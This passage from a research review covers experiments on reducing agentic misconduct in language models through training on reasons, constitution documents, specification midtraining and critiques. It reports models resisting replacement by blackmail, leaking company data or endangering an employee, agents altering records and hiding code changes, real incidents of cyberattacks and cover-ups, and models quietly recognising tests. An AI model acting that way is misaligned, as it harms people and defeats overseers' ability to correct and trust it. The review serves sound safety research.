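The model may also have learned so little from the plain examples because it had written them itself. Sonnet 4 already declined most of the time, so training on its own refusals mainly raised the probability of responses it was likely to give anyway. With the instructions, it wrote responses that it would seldom have produced otherwise, so it could learn something new from training on them.

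Research on another company's model gives a further reason to expect little from filtering. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 general prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model committed blackmail in a version of Anthropic's test. The blackmail largely disappeared when the researchers instead used Olmo's original training answers, which two other models had written.

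Much of this effect came from 540 prompts on which either set of answers involved role-play. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts, the trained model stopped blackmailing, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on Olmo's answers was also slightly worse at noticing the opportunity for blackmail. Even when it did notice, it blackmailed less often than the other trained models.

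If a model picks up its teacher's habits even from answers that don't display them, removing the bad examples won't remove the habits. On this account, Kutasov and colleagues' plain examples failed because Sonnet 4 had written them in its usual way, and the instructions worked because they made Sonnet 4 write like a more scrupulous model. The stated reasons would then be one sign of that change in the writing, and may not be what made the training work.

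### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test makes good results hard to interpret, so Kutasov and colleagues also looked for training data that resembled the tests much less. The best they found was a set of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Claude has no stake in the outcome and takes no action itself.

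In one randomly chosen example, the user is responsible for protecting a power grid from hackers. Staff must approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers have begun to exploit the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, because the decision needs people who know the grid. It asks what caused the earlier blackout, suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse, and notes that the company could speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

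The researchers used Claude to produce these conversations in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it.
5. Write a response, with a temporary instruction encouraging agreement with the constitution.
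6. Review the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to agree with it as closely as possible.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. When Kutasov and colleagues left out step 4, the misconduct rate rose to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they left out step 6, it rose to 19%, just below the untrained model's 22%.

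Step 6 consists of critique followed by revision, as in Constitutional AI, and the model trains only on the revised response. It is uncertain how much the critique contributes, because large models in the Constitutional AI work revised about as well without one, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. The gap between 19% and 1% therefore measures the combined effect of critique and revision.

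The 19% result counts against a simple version of the claim that reasons matter more than actions. Advice about a dilemma consists largely of reasons, and step 5 already called for a response in keeping with the constitution. Yet without the rewrite, training on this advice had almost no effect. Evidently, including reasons in the training text was not enough, and the improvement depended on the quality of those reasons or on the conduct they recommended.

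The rewrite also makes it harder to compare the advice with the near-test scenarios. Training on the advice took about 28 times less text to reach the same score, but the near-test responses had gone through a step like step 5 and not one like step 6. Without step 6, the advice did much worse than near-test scenarios with ethical reasoning. If the near-test responses had been rewritten with the same care, far less text might have been enough for them too.

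### Results on the broader audit

The advice-trained model's advantage was clearest on the automated audit, where it had the lowest overall rate of misconduct among the models compared. The models trained on scenarios similar to the test improved greatly on the honeypots but not on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on a test is risky because it can hide a problem without doing much to solve it.

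This result is good evidence that low misconduct on one test can coexist with little change elsewhere, which is the pattern suppression would produce, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of teaching reasons. The larger near-test set in the audit comparison appears to be the one with ethical reasoning, since the researchers describe scaling that method up to 85 million tokens. If so, both models were trained on reasons, and only one generalised well. The difference between them was then the kind of situation in the training data, along with the extra rewriting.

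The advice also resembled the tests more than its format suggests. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asking which principles in the constitution were relevant. Both the advice and the honeypots involve someone who could reach a goal by evading oversight. The model still had to generalise from advice about users' actions to its own conduct, but its training had already covered similar moral questions.

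Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on near-test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which came later. Anthropic changed many other things between these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the near-test scenarios.

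### Documents and stories about the constitution

If the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, teaching the constitution more fully might work too. Kutasov and colleagues tried this by training pretrained models on text resembling ordinary web pages, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, that discussed the constitution. They then briefly fine-tuned the models on general conversations to make them usable as assistants. Anthropic has also separately studied this order of training, in which a model learns its specification before it learns from examples.

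To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide them into thousands of subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. Another instance of Claude then listed where a draft departed from the constitution and wrote an improved version. Explanatory critiques therefore partly shaped these documents, as they did the advice, although the trained model never sees the critiques themselves.

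Part of the text was fiction. A pretrained model wrote one set of stories after being prompted with the constitution and asked to write about a superintelligent AI that embodied it. Another set of about 12,000 stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated its thoughts and feelings. Many of these described ordinary exchanges with users, and none specifically targeted the honeypots. Adding this second set to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

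Training on a large collection of documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a substantial drop given that the text had nothing to do with blackmail. Misconduct was still far more common than after training on the advice, which used much less text. The figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the document training started from a model with little safety training, and 65% is a rate for blackmail alone, while 22% is an average over three tests.

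The researchers valued stories because narration can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. But they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. Training a model on the same stories without the inner monologue would test what the reasons added. The stories may have worked mostly by changing the model's predictions of how an AI character behaves. This fits the researchers' explanation of the original failure, that Claude fell back on what it had learned from fiction.

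A model could also memorise the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this by comparing models trained on different mixtures of documents. The models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and committed blackmail less often. However, the models were trained on different amounts of text. Training on more text could have improved recall and conduct separately, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour.

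However, models had evidently learned from this training what their developers say Claude believes, but they gave different answers when the researchers asked "what do you think" instead of what Claude thinks. The gap persisted after further training on good examples and appeared even in Opus 4.5. The researchers take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has read about.

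### What survived reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and could undo their effects. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. They trained the other three on the constitutional documents first, then gave one the same general fine-tuning, trained another on high-quality examples of harmless conduct, and trained the third on answers about its values and beliefs. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness.

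Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. The documents therefore gave the model an advantage that ordinary training alone did not soon match.

This was an easy test, though, because the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at completing tasks, which can reward cutting corners. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. They also report that reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution but not scores on open-ended questions about values, and they can't explain why.

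The study comes closest to training on scores alone in its runs of a scaled-down version of Anthropic's usual training process, where misconduct on the honeypots fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. But the model was scored on its replies to harmful requests in chat. It never received a low score for blackmailing someone, so the result doesn't show what effect penalising blackmail without giving reasons would have had.

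### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are insufficient and that the model must learn why the behaviour makes sense. Their results support a less specific claim, that better training text produced better conduct. The better text usually contained more and better reasons, but it also differed in who or what had shaped it, what the model did in it, and how closely it followed the constitution.

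Some of the study's improvements did not come from teaching the model reasons. In one set of experiments, the researchers added definitions of irrelevant tools and longer, more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful chat requests. They left the users' requests unchanged and still trained the model on scores. Mixing in these altered versions made the model's conduct on the honeypots improve faster, by a small but significant amount. Presumably the model had learned to associate safety only with chat, and seeing tools during safety training weakened that association.

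Changing the prompt's instructions could also strengthen the effect of good examples. When the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before well-behaved responses during training, misconduct fell further. The model was learning to behave well despite the instruction, which is harder than behaving well without it. The change did not include any explanation of why ruthlessness is wrong.

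Reinforcement learning can also produce broad changes in conduct. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and accepting human correction improved its behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. After 100 steps of GRPO on their own scenarios, the model did better in areas the training hadn't covered and was harder to corrupt by assigning it a bad persona.

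They found much weaker effects in two newer models, perhaps because those models had less room to improve or needed better data. Still, the success with gpt-oss-20b shows that a policy can learn a fairly general tendency from scores without a trainer's explanation, though the scores may have conveyed some of what an explanation would.

The reasons may still have contributed to the improvement. The drop from 15% to 3% on near-test scenarios is large, and the two sets of responses had the same kind of prompt and passed the same filter. A careful comparison would also hold the recommended actions constant. Researchers could delete the justifications from the rewritten advice, keep every recommendation, and train a second model on the result. Kim and Kim did something similar when they separated refusal statements from rationales. A third model could receive only low scores for bad advice, which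 would add the missing comparison with rejection without reasons.

### Recognising a test

A model may also do well on a honeypot because it recognises that it is being tested. In the original case study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Training that made Claude more likely to suspect a test could therefore lower the blackmail rate without changing what Claude would do in a situation it believed was real.

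Near-test training seems especially likely to have this effect. The scenarios all have roughly the same plot, in which an AI with a strong goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it. After thousands of these, a model could learn that this plot indicates a test. That would explain the low rate on the honeypots and the lack of improvement on the audit, but a narrow habit of declining in familiar scenarios would explain both equally well. The concern applies directly to Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models trained on these scenarios. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on how research into model internals can help with safety, cites Anthropic's work on that model's evaluation awareness as an influential example.

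The advice has no such plot, and the model trained on it also did better on the audit, so it probably learned more than how to spot one kind of trap. But the audit is artificial too, and a model that had learned to notice questions about oversight and answer them as Anthropic would like might do well on both tests.

Reading the model's explanations won't settle the matter. In a published response to the blackmail scenario, the advice-trained model considers five options, including blackmail, and decides to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders approved it. It adds that people should shut down an AI that would use blackmail to stay running. The response never mentions that the scenario might be a test. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which a later model, Claude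 Opus 4.6, apparently took a situation to be an evaluation without saying so.

Their method trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Some descriptions referred to an evaluation when the model's output did not. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods. A similar analysis of the advice-trained and near-test models could show whether either had become quicker to suspect a test. If suppressing that suspicion made one model resume blackmail but not the other, that would be strong evidence about what each had learned.

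Conversely, the high blackmail rates may have overstated what Claude would originally have done in a real company, if it was playing a part in a story. Researchers at Google DeepMind similarly attribute Gemini's blackmail to a general tendency to role-play. Training could lower a model's blackmail rate by making it take such scenarios more seriously or by making it suspicious of them, but only the first change should improve its conduct when the stakes are real.

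### Failures outside the original tests

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in the evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues still can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own, because their honeypots cover three kinds of misdeed and even the audit covers a limited set of failures. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods' effects change with scale. Other companies might get different results because the experiments depended on Anthropic's models, training process and constitution.

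A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog says the company has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also describes failures found in a broader search of simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid changes to code, mislabelled transcripts and coached a person standing in for someone else. These examples show that a well-known test can miss other kinds of misconduct, but they don't show how often a model trained on reasons would fail compared with one trained without them.

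Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents outside simulations in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

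Lindsey's remark is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, and it doesn't compare training with reasons to training without them. It is compatible with the finding that advice generalised better than near-test scenarios, since the better method can still fall well short. But Anthropic has used Kutasov and colleagues' techniques on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. If the remark covers those models, as its date suggests, teaching Claude the reasons for its conduct has not been enough to make that conduct reliable across situations.

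## Training on the reasons behind rules before training on examples

Kutasov and colleagues simultaneously changed the reasoning in their training text and the conduct it recommended, so their results couldn't show which change mattered. A cleaner test keeps the examples of conduct identical and varies only the reasons a model has learned for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

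Training on reasons first is meant to address a general problem with training on examples: the same examples fit many principles. A model trained to refuse requests such as hacking a neighbour's wifi could be learning to protect privacy, to obey the law or to refuse any request containing the word "hack". Developers can't provide examples of every situation the model will meet.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on examples. In this stage, the model is trained on a large and varied collection of synthetic documents about its specification, a developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. Training on the documents about Claude's constitution also came before fine-tuning on examples.

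The experiments on this method measure behaviour and stated preferences, not skill. They compare models that learned different reasons or no reasons, but they don't include a model trained on rejection without explanation.

### One set of examples, two lessons

In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specifications for Llama-3.1-8B with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by a preference for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other by a preference for things associated with American culture. They turned each specification into documents and trained one copy of the model on each set. The pro-America documents in the *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset include a survey of the food preferences of "Llama", Meta's AI assistant, and a review of an organic Monterey Jack that Llama supposedly wrote.

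The researchers then trained both copies on the same chat transcripts, which showed the cheese preferences and fitted either explanation. They counted how often each copy expressed the value from its specification in unrelated areas. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the pro-America documents more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training four times.

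The documents could have produced this result by teaching the value directly, in which case the cheese examples were irrelevant, or by changing what the model learned from the examples. Only the second would show that a stated reason alters how a model generalises from behaviour. Li and colleagues had some evidence for it, because copies trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly.

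Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked harder at this point. They reran the experiment on six models and calculated

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where each $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value after the training named in the subscript. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with the cheese examples, 60% with the documents and 75% with both. The separate effects of 2 and 10 points would add up to 62%, so the remaining 13 points come from the combination. If the documents only taught the value directly, $I$ should be about zero.

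| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve values are reliably above zero, though Gemma's value for America is only barely so. Llama, the model in the original experiment, has the largest effect for America and none for affordability. A positive value can overstate the method's benefit. In OLMo, adding the cheese examples to the pro-America documents made the model less pro-American, and $I$ was positive only because the examples caused an even larger drop in the copy without documents.

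Baines and colleagues conclude that the documents clearly taught the values directly but had only a small and inconsistent effect on what the examples taught. They trained each version only once, and the replication isn't exact because they had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Still, their findings weaken the most interesting reading of the cheese result, that documents work by explaining the examples. Documents can determine which value a model shows after identical fine-tuning, but it's less certain that they usually do so in this way.

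### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a version of the agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model facing replacement could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. The specification addressed this situation directly by explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with a single reply, very different from the long email tasks in the test.

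The main competing method was fine-tuning on such conversations with written reasoning included, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues later reran the tests on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives the rate of misconduct in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
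| Ordinary chat model | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Examples with reasoning | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The result for Qwen2.5 is large and robust. For Qwen3, reasoned examples alone produced most of the improvement, and the documents added about three points in the repeat. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) also retested the Qwen3 models on two of the scenarios. On average, the documents lowered misconduct from 12.3% to 4.3%, but all of the improvement was in the scenario where the model could copy data out of the company. The rate there fell from 20.0% to zero. In the other scenario, where the model could cause someone's death, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

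The examples didn't need to include the reasons. On both models, training on documents and then on examples without reasoning worked better than training on examples with reasoning but no documents. This could help developers who want to read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and would rather not train on it directly.

Training on documents also reduced the number of examples a model needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, models trained on the documents matched models trained without them using about 40 times fewer examples. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer examples when the examples had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios don't count the documents themselves.

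Near the largest amount of data tested, Qwen3 almost stopped misbehaving after training on reasoned examples alone. The test could therefore no longer distinguish this method from Li and colleagues' method, though a harder test might. Li and colleagues accept that their method might add little to the much heavier reasoning training that companies use.

The method's released models had also become worse at other tasks, which the original evaluation didn't measure. De la Fuente and Conmy tested them on graduate-level science questions, on which the original Qwen3 scores about 70%. The model trained on reasoned examples scored 46.0%, partly because it often didn't reach a final answer, and the one trained on the documents first scored 56.6%. The scores probably fell because Claude wrote the examples, which pushed Qwen into an unfamiliar way of reasoning. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a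 new model on Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts, it scored 68.7% and still misbehaved in only about 4% of runs, so the good behaviour wasn't just a result of lost ability.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of giving reasons, though, because the documents contained both rules and the arguments for them, and the comparison models weren't trained on any such documents.

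### Reasons against subrules

Li and colleagues tested which part of a specification matters by writing three versions with the same five core rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into enough subrules to match the second version's length. They trained Qwen models on documents and reasoned examples for each version, with equal amounts of text.

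Adding reasons to the rules and adding subrules both reduced misconduct in the agent tests. The improvement from subrules counts against the view that a model needs reasons to generalise from rules. The subrules are also a good control for length, which few of the experiments on critiques included.

Training with reasons worked better against one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. Reasons plausibly help because they make rules harder to reinterpret. A rule against "unauthorised access" could be read as not covering guessing a neighbour's password, but that reading is harder to defend when the rule comes with an explanation about the neighbour's privacy.

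However, these figures come from reading the models' reasoning, and a model that has read more justifications may simply write better ones. Li and colleagues also describe the examples in the three versions only as equal in length, whereas the cheese experiment used identical examples. If they wrote separate examples for each specification, the model got the reasons from the examples as well as the documents.

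A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, using documents, examples and then reinforcement learning. One constitution gave no reason for the rules, one told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. The models learned these motives and could cite them when asked about their choices, but they differed little in honesty, misconduct or ability. When the researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, all three gave harmful answers about equally often, and the model whose rules derived from loyalty argued them away as readily as the other two.

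This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding about reinterpreted policies, but the reasons differed greatly in quality. Khursheed and colleagues' constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason is about protecting a reputation, and it gives little help in deciding what counts as harm. Direct rewards for breaking rules may also overwhelm any reason. Since the researchers trained only one model per constitution, they could also have missed a modest effect. The experiment does show that attaching some value to a rule isn't enough.

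De la Fuente and Conmy tested, in a much simpler setting, whether the content of a reason matters. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But an unrelated sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised the rate, to 62.5%.

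The researchers have no explanation for that. The cause may be the same as in Kim and Kim's experiment, where the fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" shaped what followed regardless of its meaning. Other irrelevant sentences had weaker effects, down to 21.5%, so the content of the reason also mattered. But without the irrelevant sentences for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the reason.

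The same paper comes close to running the experiment that Kutasov and colleagues' study lacked. De la Fuente and Conmy took advice that gave weight to animal suffering, kept the practical recommendations, and replaced the reasons about animals with ordinary practical ones. On new questions, a model trained on the original advice showed more concern for animals than one trained on the altered version. This would be expected if reasons matter, but the judge scored how much concern each answer expressed, and a model trained on text about animal suffering will naturally write more about it. The test would be better evidence about conduct if the judge had scored only the recommendations.

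### Documents and critiques

The cheese experiment remains the strongest controlled evidence that stated reasons can steer how a model generalises, because two copies trained on identical examples ended up with different values. It supports the claim that text can settle an ambiguity that examples leave open, which is one part of the case for explanatory critique. Baines and colleagues' results cast doubt on the size of the effect, but it was present in at least some models.

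The reasons in these experiments are very different from critiques, though. The model is trained on them before it has learned the behaviour, and they describe an assistant's values in general. A critique of the VeryEasyHack answer would come after the model had written it and would describe what was wrong with it. Training on the reasons first might give them more influence, because the model can relate each later example to them. A critique might work better because it addresses a mistake the model actually makes, but no experiment has compared the two.

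The researchers also used far more text than a critique contains, repeating a few principles across tens of millions of tokens in every format they could think of. A critique is usually a few sentences about one output. To use critiques in this way, a trainer might have to collect thousands of them and write documents about the principles they share.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, training first on documents and then on example conversations. In a small comparison, they replaced the example conversations with direct preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad answers. At first this made the bad answers less likely without making the good ones more likely, which is the failure that the analysis of penalties predicts. A modified version avoided this and sometimes did slightly better than imitating the good answers. Each pair corrects a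 bad answer with a good one, so the comparison does not test rejection alone.

### Conflicting examples and later training

A model may lose a value it learned from documents if later training conflicts with it. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented shipping business, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

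When the charter and profit later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This reproduces the cheese result in a much larger model. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the opposite approach, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model sought profit 46% of the time. The charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

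The documents in this experiment describe in detail what clerks do but explain little about why a fair system is worth having, so their effect might have lasted longer if they had given better reasons. The agent tests offer some support for that. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples for Qwen2.5 with bad ones, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on Li and colleagues' documents and reached 65% in the model trained without them. At 20% bad examples, misconduct in the model with documents was back at the level of the ordinary chat model, though still lower than in the model without them. Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve, but it began at about 50% misconduct with no bad examples, which doesn't match the 5% they report elsewhere.

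Documents also helped less with rules that the examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. Reading about the other two raised the large model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of the two clauses with descriptions of the same length, so some of the benefit of reading about a rule evidently comes from seeing it applied.

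Harmless training can also weaken the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the released Qwen3 models on the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. The model trained without documents lost up to 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the one trained with them lost up to 39%. They ran this experiment once, but the large difference is some of the better evidence that documents make good conduct more durable. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that later training also reduced the benefit of constitutional documents in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Adding the weight changes from the documents after the other training could prevent this loss.

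Reinforcement learning may be a harder test than further imitation. Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma model the charter documents and then trained it on the ambiguous voyages in two ways. After imitation of the correct choices, it followed the charter 34 points more often than a model without the documents. After reinforcement learning on the same voyages, with no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Both models then leaned towards profit, a motive the documents hadn't taught, even though the scores were also compatible with following the charter.

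OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had already given grounds for caution in March 2026. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, many of which included reasons for rejecting the alternative, and then gave it reasoning training. On agentic tests, it did no better than a model trained without the documents or one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. The study didn't test Li and colleagues' method, because the documents didn't explain a specification and weren't followed by examples of the intended conduct. It does suggest that stories containing reasons aren't enough without those two things.

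Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini. Training on documents improved its behaviour on most tests that differed from the training data, often adding to the gain from example conversations. But for many weeks the researchers got no benefit from the documents and often damaged the model's abilities. They had better results when they started from a pretrained model, planned what each document should show and why, and had every draft criticised and rewritten. Their early models could list the intended traits when asked but didn't reliably act on them.

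## Critiques that are wrong, overapplied or only recited

A model that can list the traits its developers want, but doesn't act on them, has learned only to recite an explanation. Explanatory feedback can also fail because the model applies it to cases it doesn't fit, or because the explanation itself is wrong.

### Feedback applied in the wrong places

A user who tells an assistant "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" presumably doesn't mind emojis in messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would apply such feedback only where it was meant to apply. They used 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some situations. They wrote half themselves and generated the other half with GPT-4. One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. That should change the model's response to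 a request for a queue class in Python, but not to a question about good C++ libraries or an unrelated one about the Haitian revolution.

Their method, C3PO, turns the feedback into training examples. GPT-4 reads the sentence and writes requests that it covers, along with similar-looking requests that it doesn't. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, answers them all, and also answers a set of unrelated requests. Where the feedback applies, the model then revises its answer to follow it, which gives a preferred answer and a rejected one. Everywhere else, its original answer becomes the target. The loss is

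$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{covered}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar}).$$

The first term uses direct preference optimisation to move the model towards its revised answers. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning on its old answers, which preserves its existing behaviour.

The table's middle column gives the improvement in following the feedback where it applies, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the average size of the change where the feedback doesn't apply, so zero is ideal.

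| Method | Where the feedback applies | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, reasoning first about relevance | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus old answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The model followed the feedback best when it was in the prompt, but it also changed its behaviour a great deal where the feedback didn't apply, even though the prompt told it to be selective. C3PO cut this unwanted change by about 70%, more than the 30% in the paper's abstract, and kept most of the wanted change. DPO on the same pairs, without the examples of where to leave the behaviour alone, did worst both where the feedback applied and where it didn't. Its low score where the feedback applied suggests that the unconstrained training also damaged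 the model's answers more generally.

The trained model never receives the feedback as input. The feedback was useful because GPT-4 could infer from it when the lesson should apply, then write some requests where it should and others where it shouldn't. Xue and colleagues did something similar for refusals when they paired harmful requests with harmless versions, but here a written instruction determined which pairs to write.

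Stephan and colleagues found that the constraint could also be too strict. When they trained the model to match its full original probabilities outside the feedback's scope, rather than just training it on its old answers, it followed the feedback less well within that scope. They also tested ten pairs of separately learned pieces of feedback, and found that adding together the weight changes from both worked about as well as using each alone.

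The test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, so they don't show whether the model would respect the limit in an unfamiliar kind of situation. Also, the feedback consisted of preferences about style and format, with no reasons and no criticism of a particular answer.

More capable models still overapply preferences. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the stored profiles of ten invented users, each with five preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and courts. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each message, keeping only clear cases. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten could recall every preference when asked, so they failed at judging where to use them. The researchers also tried instructing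 the models to leave out unsuitable preferences.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 12.8 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 21.5 | 87.3 | 86.6 |

Written reasoning alone didn't help. In the two model families that Yoon and colleagues tested with reasoning on and off, it made the models apply more preferences of both kinds. The explicit instruction worked much better, and it reduced the wanted behaviour far less than asking for a relevance check had in the older Mistral model. The two studies use different measures, but the results suggest that newer models can often tell where a preference belongs but don't reliably check unless asked. The preferences were in the prompt,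 so the study doesn't show whether training on them would make the problem worse.

### Learning from a critic that makes mistakes

People may have to supervise models that outperform them at a task, and their criticism will sometimes be wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, studied this by having small models criticise larger ones. They argue that a critic doesn't need to solve a problem to be useful, since a comment such as "check the boundary case" can help a stronger model use knowledge it already has.

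They first tested this without training. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter version criticised the answer, and the larger model revised it. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, the instruction-following test. In a separate test on 60 competition problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

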